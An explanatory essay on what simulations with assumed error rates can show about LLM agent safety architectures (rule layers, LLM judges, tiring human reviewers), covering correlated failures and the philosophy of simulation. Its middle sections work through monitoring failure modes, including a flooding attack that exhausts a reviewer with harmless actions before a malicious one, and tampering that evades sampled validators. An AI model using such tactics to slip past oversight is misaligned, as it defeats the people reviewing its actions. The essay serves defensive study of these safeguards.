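# What simulation studies with assumed error rates can and cannot show about LLM safety architectures

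## What a simulation with assumed error rates is

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that answers requests in text. An agent is an LLM connected to tools, so its output can run a command, change a file or send a message. Developers usually place checks, such as fixed rules, other models or human reviewers, between what an agent proposes and what takes effect. Sometimes several of these vote. An arrangement of such checks is called a safety architecture.

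An assumed-rate simulation is a way to study a safety architecture without running it or calling any language model. The researcher replaces each component with a random process that errs at a rate the researcher chooses, simulates thousands or millions of actions, and counts how many dangerous ones get through.

The technique comes from statistics. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, describe simulation studies as computer experiments that create data by pseudo-random sampling. Their main advantage is that the researcher sets the truth and therefore knows it. Morris, White and Crowther reviewed 100 articles from one volume of a medical statistics journal. In 97 of them the simulated data came from a parametric model, meaning a formula with adjustable values, and 69 of those 97 did not base the values on any data. That is often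 fine in statistics, where the question is whether a method recovers a known value and many values will serve, but someone judging a safety architecture usually wants to know the actual value.

### The running case

For example, a coding agent might propose actions such as shell commands and file edits, each of which is checked by two layers. One is a rule layer, a fixed program that allows or blocks an action without calling a model, typically by matching patterns in the text. The other is an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether the action is acceptable. Either layer can block the action. When the judge is uncertain, it passes the action to a human reviewer, who approves or rejects it.

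The running case follows the arrangement that Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested on 1,119 labelled agent actions. Its rule layer held 174 text patterns, and each checker could return allow, warn, block or review. *Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a similar order in its "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules let harmless actions through, a model-based classifier examines the rest, and a human steps in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. For disagreements between checkers, the running case adopts the recommendation in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) that a rejection by fixed code always override a model's approval.

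### Misses, false alarms and independence

A component's miss rate is the share of dangerous or wrong items that it lets through. Its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that it blocks or flags. The two rates have different denominators. Yang counted misses among 560 actions that should have been blocked and false alarms among 379 that should have been allowed. A designer can usually lower one rate by accepting a rise in the other. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier blocked 8.5% of benign actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

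Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm a reviewer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a 1% rate, which produces 10,000 false alarms per million benign actions. If the traffic also includes 100 dangerous actions and the checker flags 90 of them, fewer than one flag in a hundred is for a dangerous action.

A judge's miss rate is harder to calculate when the judge can refer actions to a human reviewer. One of Yang's judges answered "review" on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if every such answer counts as a catch and 9.8% if none does. The right figure depends on what the reviewer would decide, and Yang's experiment did not include a reviewer.

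The important number for the whole architecture is the joint miss rate, the share of dangerous items that every component lets through. Designers often calculate it by multiplying the components' individual miss rates. In Yang's data, the rule layer missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%, which gives a predicted joint miss rate of about 1.4%. Multiplying is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that one component's error on an item gives no information about whether another component also errs on it. Error correlation, written φ, measures the departure from independence. It is 0 when two components' errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they err on exactly the same items. Yang found φ near zero for some pairs of checkers and well above zero for others.

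False alarms become more common as checkers are added, because any one checker can block an action. Two independent checkers that each wrongly block 5% of acceptable actions will together block 9.75% of them.

Multiplying miss rates also assumes that one layer catching a problem is enough. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a design in which three layers check different things: the user's intent and the applicable policy, the state of the surroundings, and the physical execution. In this design, a plan is safe only if all three guarantees hold. If each holds 90% of the time, all three hold 72.9% of the time if they are independent, and possibly as little as 70% of the time if they are not. Readers of a simulation of "three layers" should check early whether the program requires one catch or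 all three guarantees.

### From a component to a random draw

Let the rule layer and the judge each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and leave the human out for now. For every dangerous action the program generates a random number between 0 and 1 for the rule layer. Below 0.10, the rule layer misses; otherwise it blocks. The program then generates a fresh number for the judge and applies the same test. The action takes effect only if both numbers fall below 0.10. Four actions might go like this:

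| Dangerous action | Rule layer's number | Judge's number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.31 | both block |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.55 | judge blocks |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.02 | rule layer blocks |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.09 | action takes effect |

This repeated random sampling is called the Monte Carlo method. In a simulation of a million dangerous actions, about 10,000 get through, a joint miss rate of 1%.

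The program makes the two checkers' errors independent only by drawing a new random number for the judge. If it reused the rule layer's number, both checkers would miss the same actions and the joint miss rate would be 10%, even though each checker's own miss rate would stay the same.

Two fixed error rates, such as 0.10 and 0.10, can be multiplied by hand, but simulation becomes useful when a component's behaviour depends on what happened earlier, because the algebra then gets awkward. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a human reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With *C* set at 25, reliability falls to 60% at a load of 45 reviews and reaches the floor at 65. How often the guard escalates determines how quickly the reviewer's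 reliability falls, so the two have to be simulated together.

*SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing agents through checks at fixed points in their operation, has a fuller example. Its simulated purchasing agent handles 1,000 orders per run. The program draws the order amounts from a skewed distribution and marks each supplier as new with probability 0.135. One of the five competing designs is an output filter, and the program sets its coverage at 25% of the orders that break a spending rule. The simulation represents the filter only by that percentage, without running an actual filter on any text.

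### Sampling error and assumption error

Two runs of the two-checker program will give slightly different answers because of sampling error. For a proportion *p* estimated from *n* independent repetitions, the Monte Carlo standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many repetitions. With *p* at 1%, a thousand simulated dangerous actions give a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. A million give about 0.01 percentage points, for a 95% interval of roughly 0.98% to 1.02%.

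A study should report the standard error of its estimates, but Morris and colleagues found that 93 of the 100 articles they reviewed never mentioned it. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, a template for planning such work, advises choosing the number of repetitions to reach a stated precision. That is easy here, because a standard error of 0.1 percentage points around an estimate of 1% needs only about 9,900 simulated dangerous actions.

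Assumption error is the difference between what the program assumes about the components and how they behave, and more repetitions do not reduce it. If each checker actually misses 20%, the joint miss rate under independence is 4%. If each misses 10% but on the same actions, the joint rate is 10%, about 900 standard errors from the million-run estimate of 1%. The narrow interval around that estimate is correct for the program but useless as a guide to the checkers. The 95% intervals in *SARC* have the same limitation. They come from 50 runs with different random seeds and describe how much the results vary between seeds, with the filter's coverage held at 25% in every run.

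The human reviewer in Turan's simulation shows how wrong an assumed error rate might be. Turan assumes that the reviewer is perfect when fresh, and calls this optimistic. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts, and 13.6% of them stopped it. The figure was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This gives some support to the decline that Turan assumed, but the starting rate was far below 100%. The testers may have been careless because they were working in a study environment and not on their own projects.

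Suppose a reviewer with the 13.6% catch rate checked the actions escalated by the judge in Yang's data that so often answered "review". About 41 of the 47 dangerous actions it escalated would take effect, along with the eight it allowed. That is 8.7% of the 560, much nearer to the pessimistic count than to the optimistic one. The calculation is rough because it applies a rate from one set of commands to another, but no number of simulated reviews would have revealed this result.

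Verification means checking that a simulation's code does what its equations say. For example, if the equations assume that two checkers err independently, each 10% of the time, a correct program returns a 1% rate of both erring together. Calibration means setting the parameters from measurements of the real components. Validation means comparing the simulation's output with the behavior of the real system. A simulation can pass verification without having been calibrated or validated.

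### Kinds of evidence, by closeness to use

Assumed rates are the far end of a range that finishes with records of the architecture at work.

| Kind of evidence | What fills the components' roles | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed-rate simulation | Random processes at rates the researcher chose | Programming time and a little computing |
| Simulation with measured rates | Random processes at rates taken from tests of each component | Labelled test items for every component |
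| LLM-in-the-loop experiment | Real models, on test cases | Model calls for every design and every case |
| Deployment simulation | A model not yet released, on replayed past traffic | Access to that traffic, and grading of the replies |
| Production records | The whole architecture, with live users | A system already in use, whose failures are real |

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on whether human review can keep up with growing volumes of AI output, notes that its simulation "propagates assumed parameter ranges rather than estimating them". Other studies fit two rows. Turan measured a real rule layer and a real LLM scorer on 125 actions and then added the invented reviewer, so the results on fatigue depend on that reviewer.

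Measured rates have their own sampling error, which can be much larger than the simulation's. The 17% miss rate for Anthropic's classifier comes from about nine misses in 52 real dangerous actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. A simulation that takes 17% as its input and runs a million times will produce a result that looks far more precise than that input.

LLM-in-the-loop experiments use errors from actual LLMs instead of assumed ones, but each additional design requires more runs. *RAIL Guard* (2026) compared four conditions, from no guardrail to checking each tool call and repairing the plan, across four models. That took 6,400 runs, and a fifth condition would have added 1,600. A deployment simulation also needs traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations,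 which few people outside OpenAI could have done.

Data from real use can still be a poor basis for estimating an error rate. Anthropic examined production sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, so they would not include dangerous actions that nobody flagged, which must be counted to calculate a miss rate. Misses are easy to count on a test set with planted dangers, though those dangers may not resemble the ones that occur in use.

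### Why people simulate at all

The most common reason to use a simulation is that dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the architecture misses 1% of those, one dangerous action gets through per million actions. Estimating that 1% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,500 dangerous actions, nearly fifty times as many as Anthropic had. Anthropic's set was small because an agent had to attempt each dangerous action in a real session, and someone had to capture and label it. A simulation can generate 2,500 dangerous actions in a moment, but they are all alike unless the programmer makes them differ.

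Simulation lets a designer compare dozens of versions of a system before building any of them, when there are no records to study. Turan varied the guard's threshold across its range for three reviewer capacities. With real people, each setting would have needed a separate experiment. Simulated components also help to debug a test before anyone pays for model calls. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, ran their test pipeline on six simulated agents whose true error rates they knew, and removed seven faults from it. They also found that the measurement was invalid even though the code worked as written, because the simulated agents recovered from mistakes by reading the correct answer directly from the program, which no real model could do.

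Researchers simulate human reviewers more often than any other component, because testing real ones is slow and expensive. Anthropic's study got one dangerous decision from each paid tester. Showing each person many more would have raised suspicion and changed the behaviour under study. An organisation whose reviewers are already at work can test them more cheaply by slipping known-bad items into the ordinary approval stream and counting how many they catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. Even a few hundred planted items would be enough to replace an assumed catch rate with a measured one.

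## Separating what was assumed from what was found

As a first check on a simulation, a reader can use the paper to list every input, mark each one as measured, borrowed or assumed, and work out which results follow from the assumed inputs alone. A measured input comes from a test of the component that the simulation represents. A borrowed input comes from a test of something else, such as another model, task or group of people. An assumed input is one that the researcher simply chose.

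A list of a study's assumptions should include structural choices as well as numbers. Examples are whether two checkers draw separate random numbers and whether a reviewer recovers after a break. These choices are easier to overlook than the numbers and often matter more. Researchers usually assume them even when the numbers come from tests.

A result that follows from the assumed inputs alone reflects the researcher's choices and adds no new knowledge about the components. Some of these results are trivial. If the *SARC* simulation found that the output filter missed about three quarters of the rule-breaking orders, that would only restate the filter's assumed coverage of 25%. Other results are hard to foresee from the inputs and are worth having.

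### A simulation that agrees with its own formula

*Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) provides a simple case. It presents a method for checking that text one agent receives from another came unaltered from the agreed model. The method relies on a model with fixed settings producing the same text every time on identical hardware and software. A validator can give its own copy of the model the prompt and the first part of the answer, regenerate the next segment, and compare it with the text received. To save computing, each validator checks only a few random segments.

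Suppose the answer has *k* segments, someone has tampered with *f* of them, and *q* validators each check *r* different segments. One validator misses the tampering if every segment it picks is clean. The probability of that, *m*, is the number of ways to choose *r* segments from the *k* − *f* clean ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *r* from all *k*. If the validators pick independently, at least one catches the tampering with probability 1 − m^q.

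The paper's example has 20 segments, 2 of them tampered. A validator checking one segment misses with probability 18/20, or 0.9. A validator checking two misses with probability 18/20 × 17/19, or 0.805. Everything else takes a pocket calculator:

| Validators | Segments each | Detection, by hand | Detection, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 − 0.9^5 = 41.0% | about 40% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 − 0.9^10 = 65.1% | 65% |
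| 10 | 2 | 1 − 0.805^10 = 88.5% | over 88% |

Chong and colleagues then simulated the random picking, with 10,000 trials for each point on their graph. The points fell almost exactly on the curves from the formula, as they had to, because the formula, which counts combinations of segments, and the program, which draws them, both start from the same description of the procedure. With 10,000 trials the standard error at 65% is about half a percentage point, so only a programming mistake could have produced a visible gap.

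This match, which the paper calls "strong validation for our mathematical model", is verification, because it compares the program with its own equations and not with real validators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes comparing output with an exact solution, where one exists, as a standard way to verify a program. The comparison would have exposed a bug that made a simulated validator sometimes pick the same segment twice. Validating the formula would have required tampering with real model output, having validators regenerate parts of it, and counting how often they detected the tampering.

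The 10,000 trials did not involve a language model, so they could not test the formula's assumptions about one. The formula assumes that a validator who regenerates a tampered segment always notices the tampering. If validators noticed only 80% of the time, ten of them checking one segment each would detect it in 57% of cases instead of 65%. The formula also assumes that validators choose their segments independently. If ten validators agreed to check different segments, they would detect the tampering in 76% of cases.

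The formula has no term for an honest segment that fails the comparison, but Chong and colleagues found that this happens. When they generated text on one model of graphics processor and checked it on another, verification failed because the two chips round numbers slightly differently. They conclude that every participant needs identical hardware and software. If 2% of honest segments still failed, ten validators checking one segment each would reject 18% of honest answers.

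The paper also includes measured times. Generating a 792-token answer with the Llama 3 model took 32.13 seconds, and regenerating its last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) At that rate, a segment of one twentieth of the answer, about 40 tokens, would take roughly two seconds to check. According to the formula, ten validators checking two segments each would reach 88.5% detection, which would take about 41 seconds of computing in total. A single validator could regenerate the whole answer in 32 seconds and, on the paper's assumptions, detect the tampering with certainty. The method spreads the work across validators, but at that setting it does not reduce the total.

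### Sorting the inputs of the tiring-reviewer study

Measured and assumed inputs are harder to separate in Turan's study of a human reviewer who tires, because the same graph combines them. The guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to the reviewer.

| Input | Status | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
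| Risk scores for 125 actions | Measured | Fixed rules and an LLM scorer |
| Which actions are dangerous | One person's judgement | The author labelled 42 safe, 52 needing approval and 31 to be blocked |
| How far reviewers agree | Borrowed | Three LLM "personas" standing in for people |
| That reviewers tire | Borrowed | Earlier work on deferring to experts and on security alerts |
| How fast they tire, and from what level | Assumed | A formula |
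| Relative cost of errors | Assumed | 50 for running an action that should be blocked, 5 for running one that needed approval, 1 for a false alarm |
| Mix and order of actions | Assumed | A set deliberately weighted towards hard cases |

The guard avoided missing dangerous actions only when it also escalated nearly every safe one. This finding depends on the scores and labels but not on the reviewer formula. The labels are open to dispute. Turan had the three personas (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance) label the same actions, and their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. The personas were a language model given three sets of instructions, so these results may not carry over to three people.

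A second finding, that the lowest-cost policy is to escalate almost everything, depends much more on the assumed costs. Running a safe action automatically saves one false alarm, which costs 1. Automatically running an action that should have been blocked costs 50, which is 49 more than escalating it. The set contains only 42 safe actions, so letting through a single action that should have been blocked adds more cost than avoiding every false alarm could save. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme cost ratio would move the lowest-cost policy away from escalating everything.

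The headline result is about the reviewer. If ℓ is the number of actions escalated so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)).

Turan varied the guard's threshold and recorded the share of dangerous actions that took effect, either because the guard let them run or because the tired reviewer approved them.

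| Reviewer capacity *C* | Safest escalation rate | Danger getting through at that rate | Danger getting through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the table, safety rises with the escalation rate up to a point and then falls. Whether this pattern is a discovery about oversight depends on which inputs produced each column.

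The last column uses none of the guard's scores, because every action goes to the reviewer. The result depends only on the reviewer formula and on where the dangerous actions come in the queue. If they are spread evenly through the 125 actions, the formula gives 61%, 52% and 36% for the three capacities. The published figures are a few points higher, which would happen if the dangerous actions came later than average in the queue.

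The formula also doesn't include time or a recovery period, so the reviewer's load can only rise. If a reviewer with a capacity of 25 recovered fully after every 25 actions, they would catch everything, and escalating every action would be the safest policy.

The inverted U disappears if the reviewer's reliability is constant. Let *s* be the share of dangerous actions that the guard escalates, and let *r* be the reviewer's average reliability on them. The share of dangerous actions that get through is 1 − s·r. With *r* fixed at 0.6, a guard that escalates 80% of dangerous actions lets 52% through, and one that escalates all of them lets 40% through. Escalating more never lowers *s*, so no policy is safer than full escalation when *r* is constant. An optimum below full escalation can exist only if *r* falls as the reviewer's load grows. Turan calls the curve "a direct consequence of the assumed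 monotonically-fatiguing reviewer" and not a finding about real people.

In an evenly mixed queue, reviewer fatigue alone does not push the optimum below full escalation. If the guard escalates actions at random and *C* is 25, sending 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer catches 41% of the dangerous ones, while sending all 125 catches 48%. The extra reviews still help because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. The optimum falls below full escalation only if the guard's scores carry some information, so that the actions it escalates last are mostly safe ones that use up the reviewer's attention.

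The optimum therefore depends on both the scores and the make-up of the test set. Of the 125 actions in the set, 83 (66%) are dangerous, and a perfect guard would escalate only those. Turan's optima of 64% and 72% lie on either side of that figure. In a deployment where one action in 10,000 was dangerous, a perfect guard would escalate 0.01%, so this table is not a reason to set a real guard to escalate 64% of its traffic.

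Turan argues that the danger figures are lower bounds, because real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. That follows only if the rest of the formula is right. A reviewer who started at 90% but tired half as fast could let less through than the formula predicts.

### Reproducing the flooding attack by hand

Turan uses the same formula to simulate an attack in which an adversary submits a stream of harmless filler actions and then one malicious action, hoping that the reviewer will be too tired to notice it. Turan compares a strict guard, which escalates 88% of harmless actions, with a more selective one that escalates 26%. Both false-alarm rates were measured, at two settings of the threshold.

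With the strict guard, 50 filler actions produce 44 escalations, so the malicious action is about the 45th the reviewer sees. With *C* at 25, the reviewer's reliability by then is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6, so 40% of attacks succeed, which matches the published figure. The attack's maximum success rate of about 80% is 1 minus the assumed reliability floor of 0.2. If the floor had been 0.5, the maximum would have been 50%.

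Working through the numbers shows that the strict guard uses up the reviewer's capacity after about 28 filler actions and the selective guard after about 96. That is a ratio of 3.4, whereas the paper puts the selective guard's advantage at roughly twofold. The paper's result that no short flood succeeds against the selective guard holds only if that guard escalates the malicious action every time. In the measured scores, the guard caught every dangerous action only when it also escalated nearly all the safe ones, so a threshold that lets 74% of safe actions run would let some malicious ones run too, even without a flood.

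### Whether a simulation can discover anything

Philosophers of science disagree about whether running a simulation is a way to investigate the world or only to work out what follows from existing assumptions. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, defend the second view for simulations that use random numbers. They consider discovery and inference as the two ways such a simulation could produce knowledge. Discovery requires contact with the thing under study, which an experimenter gets by setting up a system, or interfering with one, and observing what happens. Inference transforms what people already know or suppose and needs no new contact. A Monte Carlo simulation has no contact with its target, so they conclude that it is inference.

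Beisbart and Norton argue that a good simulation is designed to make the particular random draws irrelevant. This is their reply to the objection that each run looks like a small experiment because nobody knows the draws in advance. They estimate π/4 by averaging √(1 − x²) over random values of *x* between 0 and 1. With 10,000 values they get 0.785052, against a true value of 0.785398. The random numbers could equally well come from a roulette wheel, a Geiger counter or a few lines of code, and no one would learn anything about that source from the result.

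An argument can be a proof even if a person can't follow all of it. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, used a computer to solve about 100,000 separate problems. Twelve referees spent four years on it and could not confirm every part.

Beisbart and Norton rewrite simulations as premises and a conclusion, which is a useful exercise for someone judging a safety study. The flooding result comes out like this:

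1. An attacker submits 50 harmless actions and then a malicious one.
2. The guard escalates 88% of harmless actions and always escalates the malicious one.
3. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches a malicious action with probability r(ℓ).
4. So about 40% of such attacks succeed.

Only the 88% in the second premise comes from a measurement. Anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt at least one premise, and the simulation adds no evidence for any of them.

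People can still learn something from an inference, since nobody sees all the consequences of what they believe. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, holds that simulations are arguments and that scientists learn new things from them. Few readers of the fatigue formula would guess that a random guard makes full escalation the best policy again. On this account, the practical benefit of simulation is that it delivers conclusions that would be hard or impossible to reach by other means.

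The opposing side's strongest examples come from physics. *A tale of two methods* (Winsberg, 2009) describes two physicists who study colliding supersonic fluids, one with a tank and the other with a computer. Both want to learn about jets of gas near black holes, which they cannot experiment on directly, so each must argue that a stand-in is informative about the jets. Experiments, like simulations, therefore face the problem of external validity. For Winsberg, the difference between the two methods is the background knowledge that researchers use to make that argument. He also denies that a simulation merely unpacks what its theory already contained.

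Winsberg explains his reason more clearly in an earlier paper, *Simulated Experiments* (2003). The equations for such fluids are too hard to solve directly, so programmers add approximations, some of which contradict the theory. They learn which approximations to trust through years of comparison with laboratory results, and they analyse the output and hunt for errors much as experimenters do. The results therefore depend on techniques tested in practice as well as on the starting equations.

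The philosopher Wendy Parker also argues that a computer running a program is a physical system, and that what matters in any study is whether the system studied resembles its target in the relevant respects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she proposes a test for simulation results, borrowed from the philosophy of experiment: would the simulation have been unlikely to give this result if the hypothesis were false? The test distinguishes the cases above. If the sampling program had contained a serious bug, its points would probably have missed the curve, so their agreement is good evidence that the code is right. But the points would have fallen on the curve even if real validators often overlooked tampering, and the inverted U would have appeared in the fatigue simulation even if no human reviewer had ever tired.

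Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, accepts that economists use mathematical models experimentally, but ranks real experiments above them. She argues that a model can surprise its builder, whereas an experiment can also confound by producing behaviour that existing theory cannot explain. The builder can trace even a model's unexpected output back to something in the model.

Morgan's example is a classroom market that Edward Chamberlin ran in 1948. He gave students price limits taken from a standard supply-and-demand model and let them bargain. The average price was lower than the model predicted and sales were higher, and he began to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium. He could not have learned this if the rules had forced the students to trade as the model predicted. For any experiment, Morgan advises asking where the participants are free to act independently.

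In the fatigue simulation, the reviewer can only follow the formula. A person might become more suspicious after a long run of trivial requests, or start approving whole batches unread. The failed check between two graphics processors, by contrast, came from running a real model, and the detection formula did not account for it. It would not count as confounding in Morgan's sense, because rounding differences explain it.

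The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Emily Parke's objection to using surprise to distinguish experiments from simulations: simulations often surprise the people who run them, who cannot foresee every consequence and did not always write the code. That is true of large programs with many authors, but it concerns what the researchers knew rather than where the result came from. Giere (2009), in *Is computer simulation changing the face of experimentation?*, argues instead that an experiment can change confidence in a model because the experimenter has causally interacted with the target system. *Why computer simulations are not inferences* takes a middle position, granting that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments but calling them "surrogate experiments", performed knowingly on the wrong kind of object.

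The general dispute is still open, but much less of it applies to assumed-rate simulations. Winsberg's 2003 defence covers models built on well-established theory and explicitly excludes those based on speculation. Generations of laboratory work support the equations of fluid dynamics, but there is no comparable theory of how quickly a person tires of approving shell commands, and no tradition of tested approximations for simulating this. A simulation like the sampling study also makes no approximations that could add anything beyond its formula. A reader can therefore agree with Winsberg about storms and gas jets and still treat these safety simulations as arguments, to be judged by their premises.

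### What survives the check

Some conclusions need no measured inputs because they are about what is possible. For example, Turan's model describes a coherent case in which more human review does not make a system safer, which is enough to refute the claim that more review is always safer. The claim could still be true of reviewers who stay attentive, but whether a given team does so has to be measured. The counterexample does not show that any actual team is reviewing too much.

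Thresholds also count as findings, because they are conditional. If a guard sends a share s of dangerous actions to a reviewer, who catches a share r of those, then 1 − s·r of the dangerous actions get through. A designer can use this to calculate how far the reviewer's reliability can fall before extra escalation does harm. For example, if the guard sends 80% of dangerous actions to a reviewer who catches 90% of them, together they stop 72%. Escalating everything is an improvement only if the reviewer still catches more than 72% under the heavier load. This holds whatever the shape of the fatigue curve, and the designer can test real reviewers against that figure.

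The sampling formula gives thresholds in the same way. If 2 of 20 segments are tampered with and each validator checks one segment, a 95% chance of detection requires 29 validators. If only one segment is tampered with, it requires 59. Both figures hold only if validators notice the tampering whenever they check an affected segment.

A simulation can also show which unknown is most worth measuring. In the sampling scheme, detection depends heavily on the number of tampered segments, which the attacker chooses. Altering one segment instead of two lowers the detection rate of ten validators from 65% to 40%, so a designer should plan for the smallest alteration that could do harm.

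In the fatigue model, raising the reviewer's capacity from 10 to 50 moves the best escalation rate only from 64% to 72%, but cuts the danger that gets through at the best rate from 56% to 22%. A team that took the model seriously would focus on measuring how many requests its reviewers can handle before their attention slips. It would also vary the model's other inputs (a sensitivity analysis) before concluding that reviewer capacity matters most.

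## Checking whether the components fail together

The assumption that components fail independently is part of a simulation's structure, so it rarely appears among the numbers a researcher sets. Researchers can test it by running the real components on the same items and counting how often they miss the same ones.

### The joint miss rate of two checkers

If two checkers examine the same dangerous items and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of them, then

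joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the joint miss rate assuming independence, and the second corrects for errors that coincide. The formula follows from the definition of φ. If each checker gets a score of 1 for an item it misses and 0 for an item it catches, φ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of scores, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. With scores of 0 and 1, the covariance is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and the standard deviation for a checker with miss rate p is √(p(1 − p)).

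If two checkers each miss 10%, the product of their miss rates is 1% and the correction is 9% times φ. A φ of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, to 1.9%. The relative effect grows as the checkers improve. If each misses only 1%, the product is 0.01%, and a φ of 0.1 makes the joint miss rate about eleven times as large.

Correlation between checkers has the opposite effect on false alarms, reducing the share of acceptable actions that are blocked. Two checkers with false-alarm rates of 5% together block 7.7% of acceptable actions at a φ of 0.43, compared with 9.75% under independence, because many of their false alarms fall on the same actions. A simulation that wrongly assumes independence can therefore make an architecture look safer than it is while overstating how often it blocks acceptable actions.

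φ can look small even when the overlap is large, if one checker misses far more than the other. In the data from Yang, one judge missed 8 of 560 dangerous actions and another missed 95, including 5 of the same 8. Their φ is only 0.15. With miss rates that far apart, φ could not have exceeded 0.27 even if the second judge had missed all eight.

The chain rule also gives the joint miss rate as the first checker's miss rate multiplied by the second checker's miss rate on the items the first one missed. This is exact whether or not the errors are independent. The second rate is conditional, so testing the checkers on separate sets of items doesn't provide it.

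### Why hard items produce shared errors

Two checkers can miss the same items because some items are harder than others, even if the checkers share no code, training data or designer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for N-version programming, a method in which several people write the same program separately and a vote among the programs decides each output.

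For each input *x*, they define θ(*x*) as the share of programs people might write for the task that would fail on *x*. Two programs picked at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure rate is the mean of θ², whereas independence predicts the square of the mean of θ. The difference is the variance of θ, which is zero only when every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

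Suppose that 90% of dangerous actions are easy to catch, and any checker misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and any checker misses 55% of those. Each checker's overall miss rate is then 10%. If errors are independent within each group, two checkers both miss 0.25% of the easy actions and 30.25% of the hard ones. Their joint miss rate is 3.25%, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent overall, which corresponds to a φ of 0.25.

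Voting suffers even more. If a dangerous action takes effect only when a majority of checkers miss it, the same assumptions give these miss rates:

| Checkers voting | All actions equally hard | Easy and hard actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 6.2% |
| 101 | practically 0 | 8.4% |

In the last column, five checkers do better than nine. On a hard action, each checker is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding checkers makes a wrong majority more likely. Eckhardt and Lee asked whether there might be an optimal number of versions.

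Giving every dangerous action in a simulation the same 10% chance of getting past a checker assumes that all of them are equally hard to catch, which few authors would defend if they had to state it.

Different kinds of checker may find different items hard. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions built by different methods and showed that this diversity makes simultaneous failure less likely. Each method then has its own θ, and the joint miss rate exceeds the product of the individual rates by the covariance of the two θs, which can be zero or negative. If the hard tenth for a rule layer did not overlap with the hard tenth for a judge, the joint miss rate in the example would be 0.75%, slightly lower than under independence. This is the theoretical case for pairing a rule layer with a judge instead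 of pairing two judges.

### Twenty-seven programs written separately

In the 1980s, engineers were already relying on separately written programs to fail independently. For example, the Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

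Nine students at one American university and eighteen at another each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The instructors told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered questions by email to avoid accidentally giving hints in conversation. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. The test cases were different for each program so that they would not filter out the same faults from every program.

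Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million. They counted a failure if any of 241 output values differed. The programs were very reliable. All of them succeeded on more than 99% of the cases, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9%, and six never failed.

The programs nevertheless failed together substantially more often than independence predicted. On some inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, which is worse than any of them did, independence would predict about 0.0002 such inputs in a million.

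The reason may be that the students found the same parts of the problem difficult, since their answers were surprisingly similar when Knight and Leveson asked about this in a questionnaire. This fits the difficulty model, although the experiment covered only one problem and the programmers were students, most with only a few months' work experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described the experiment incorrectly.

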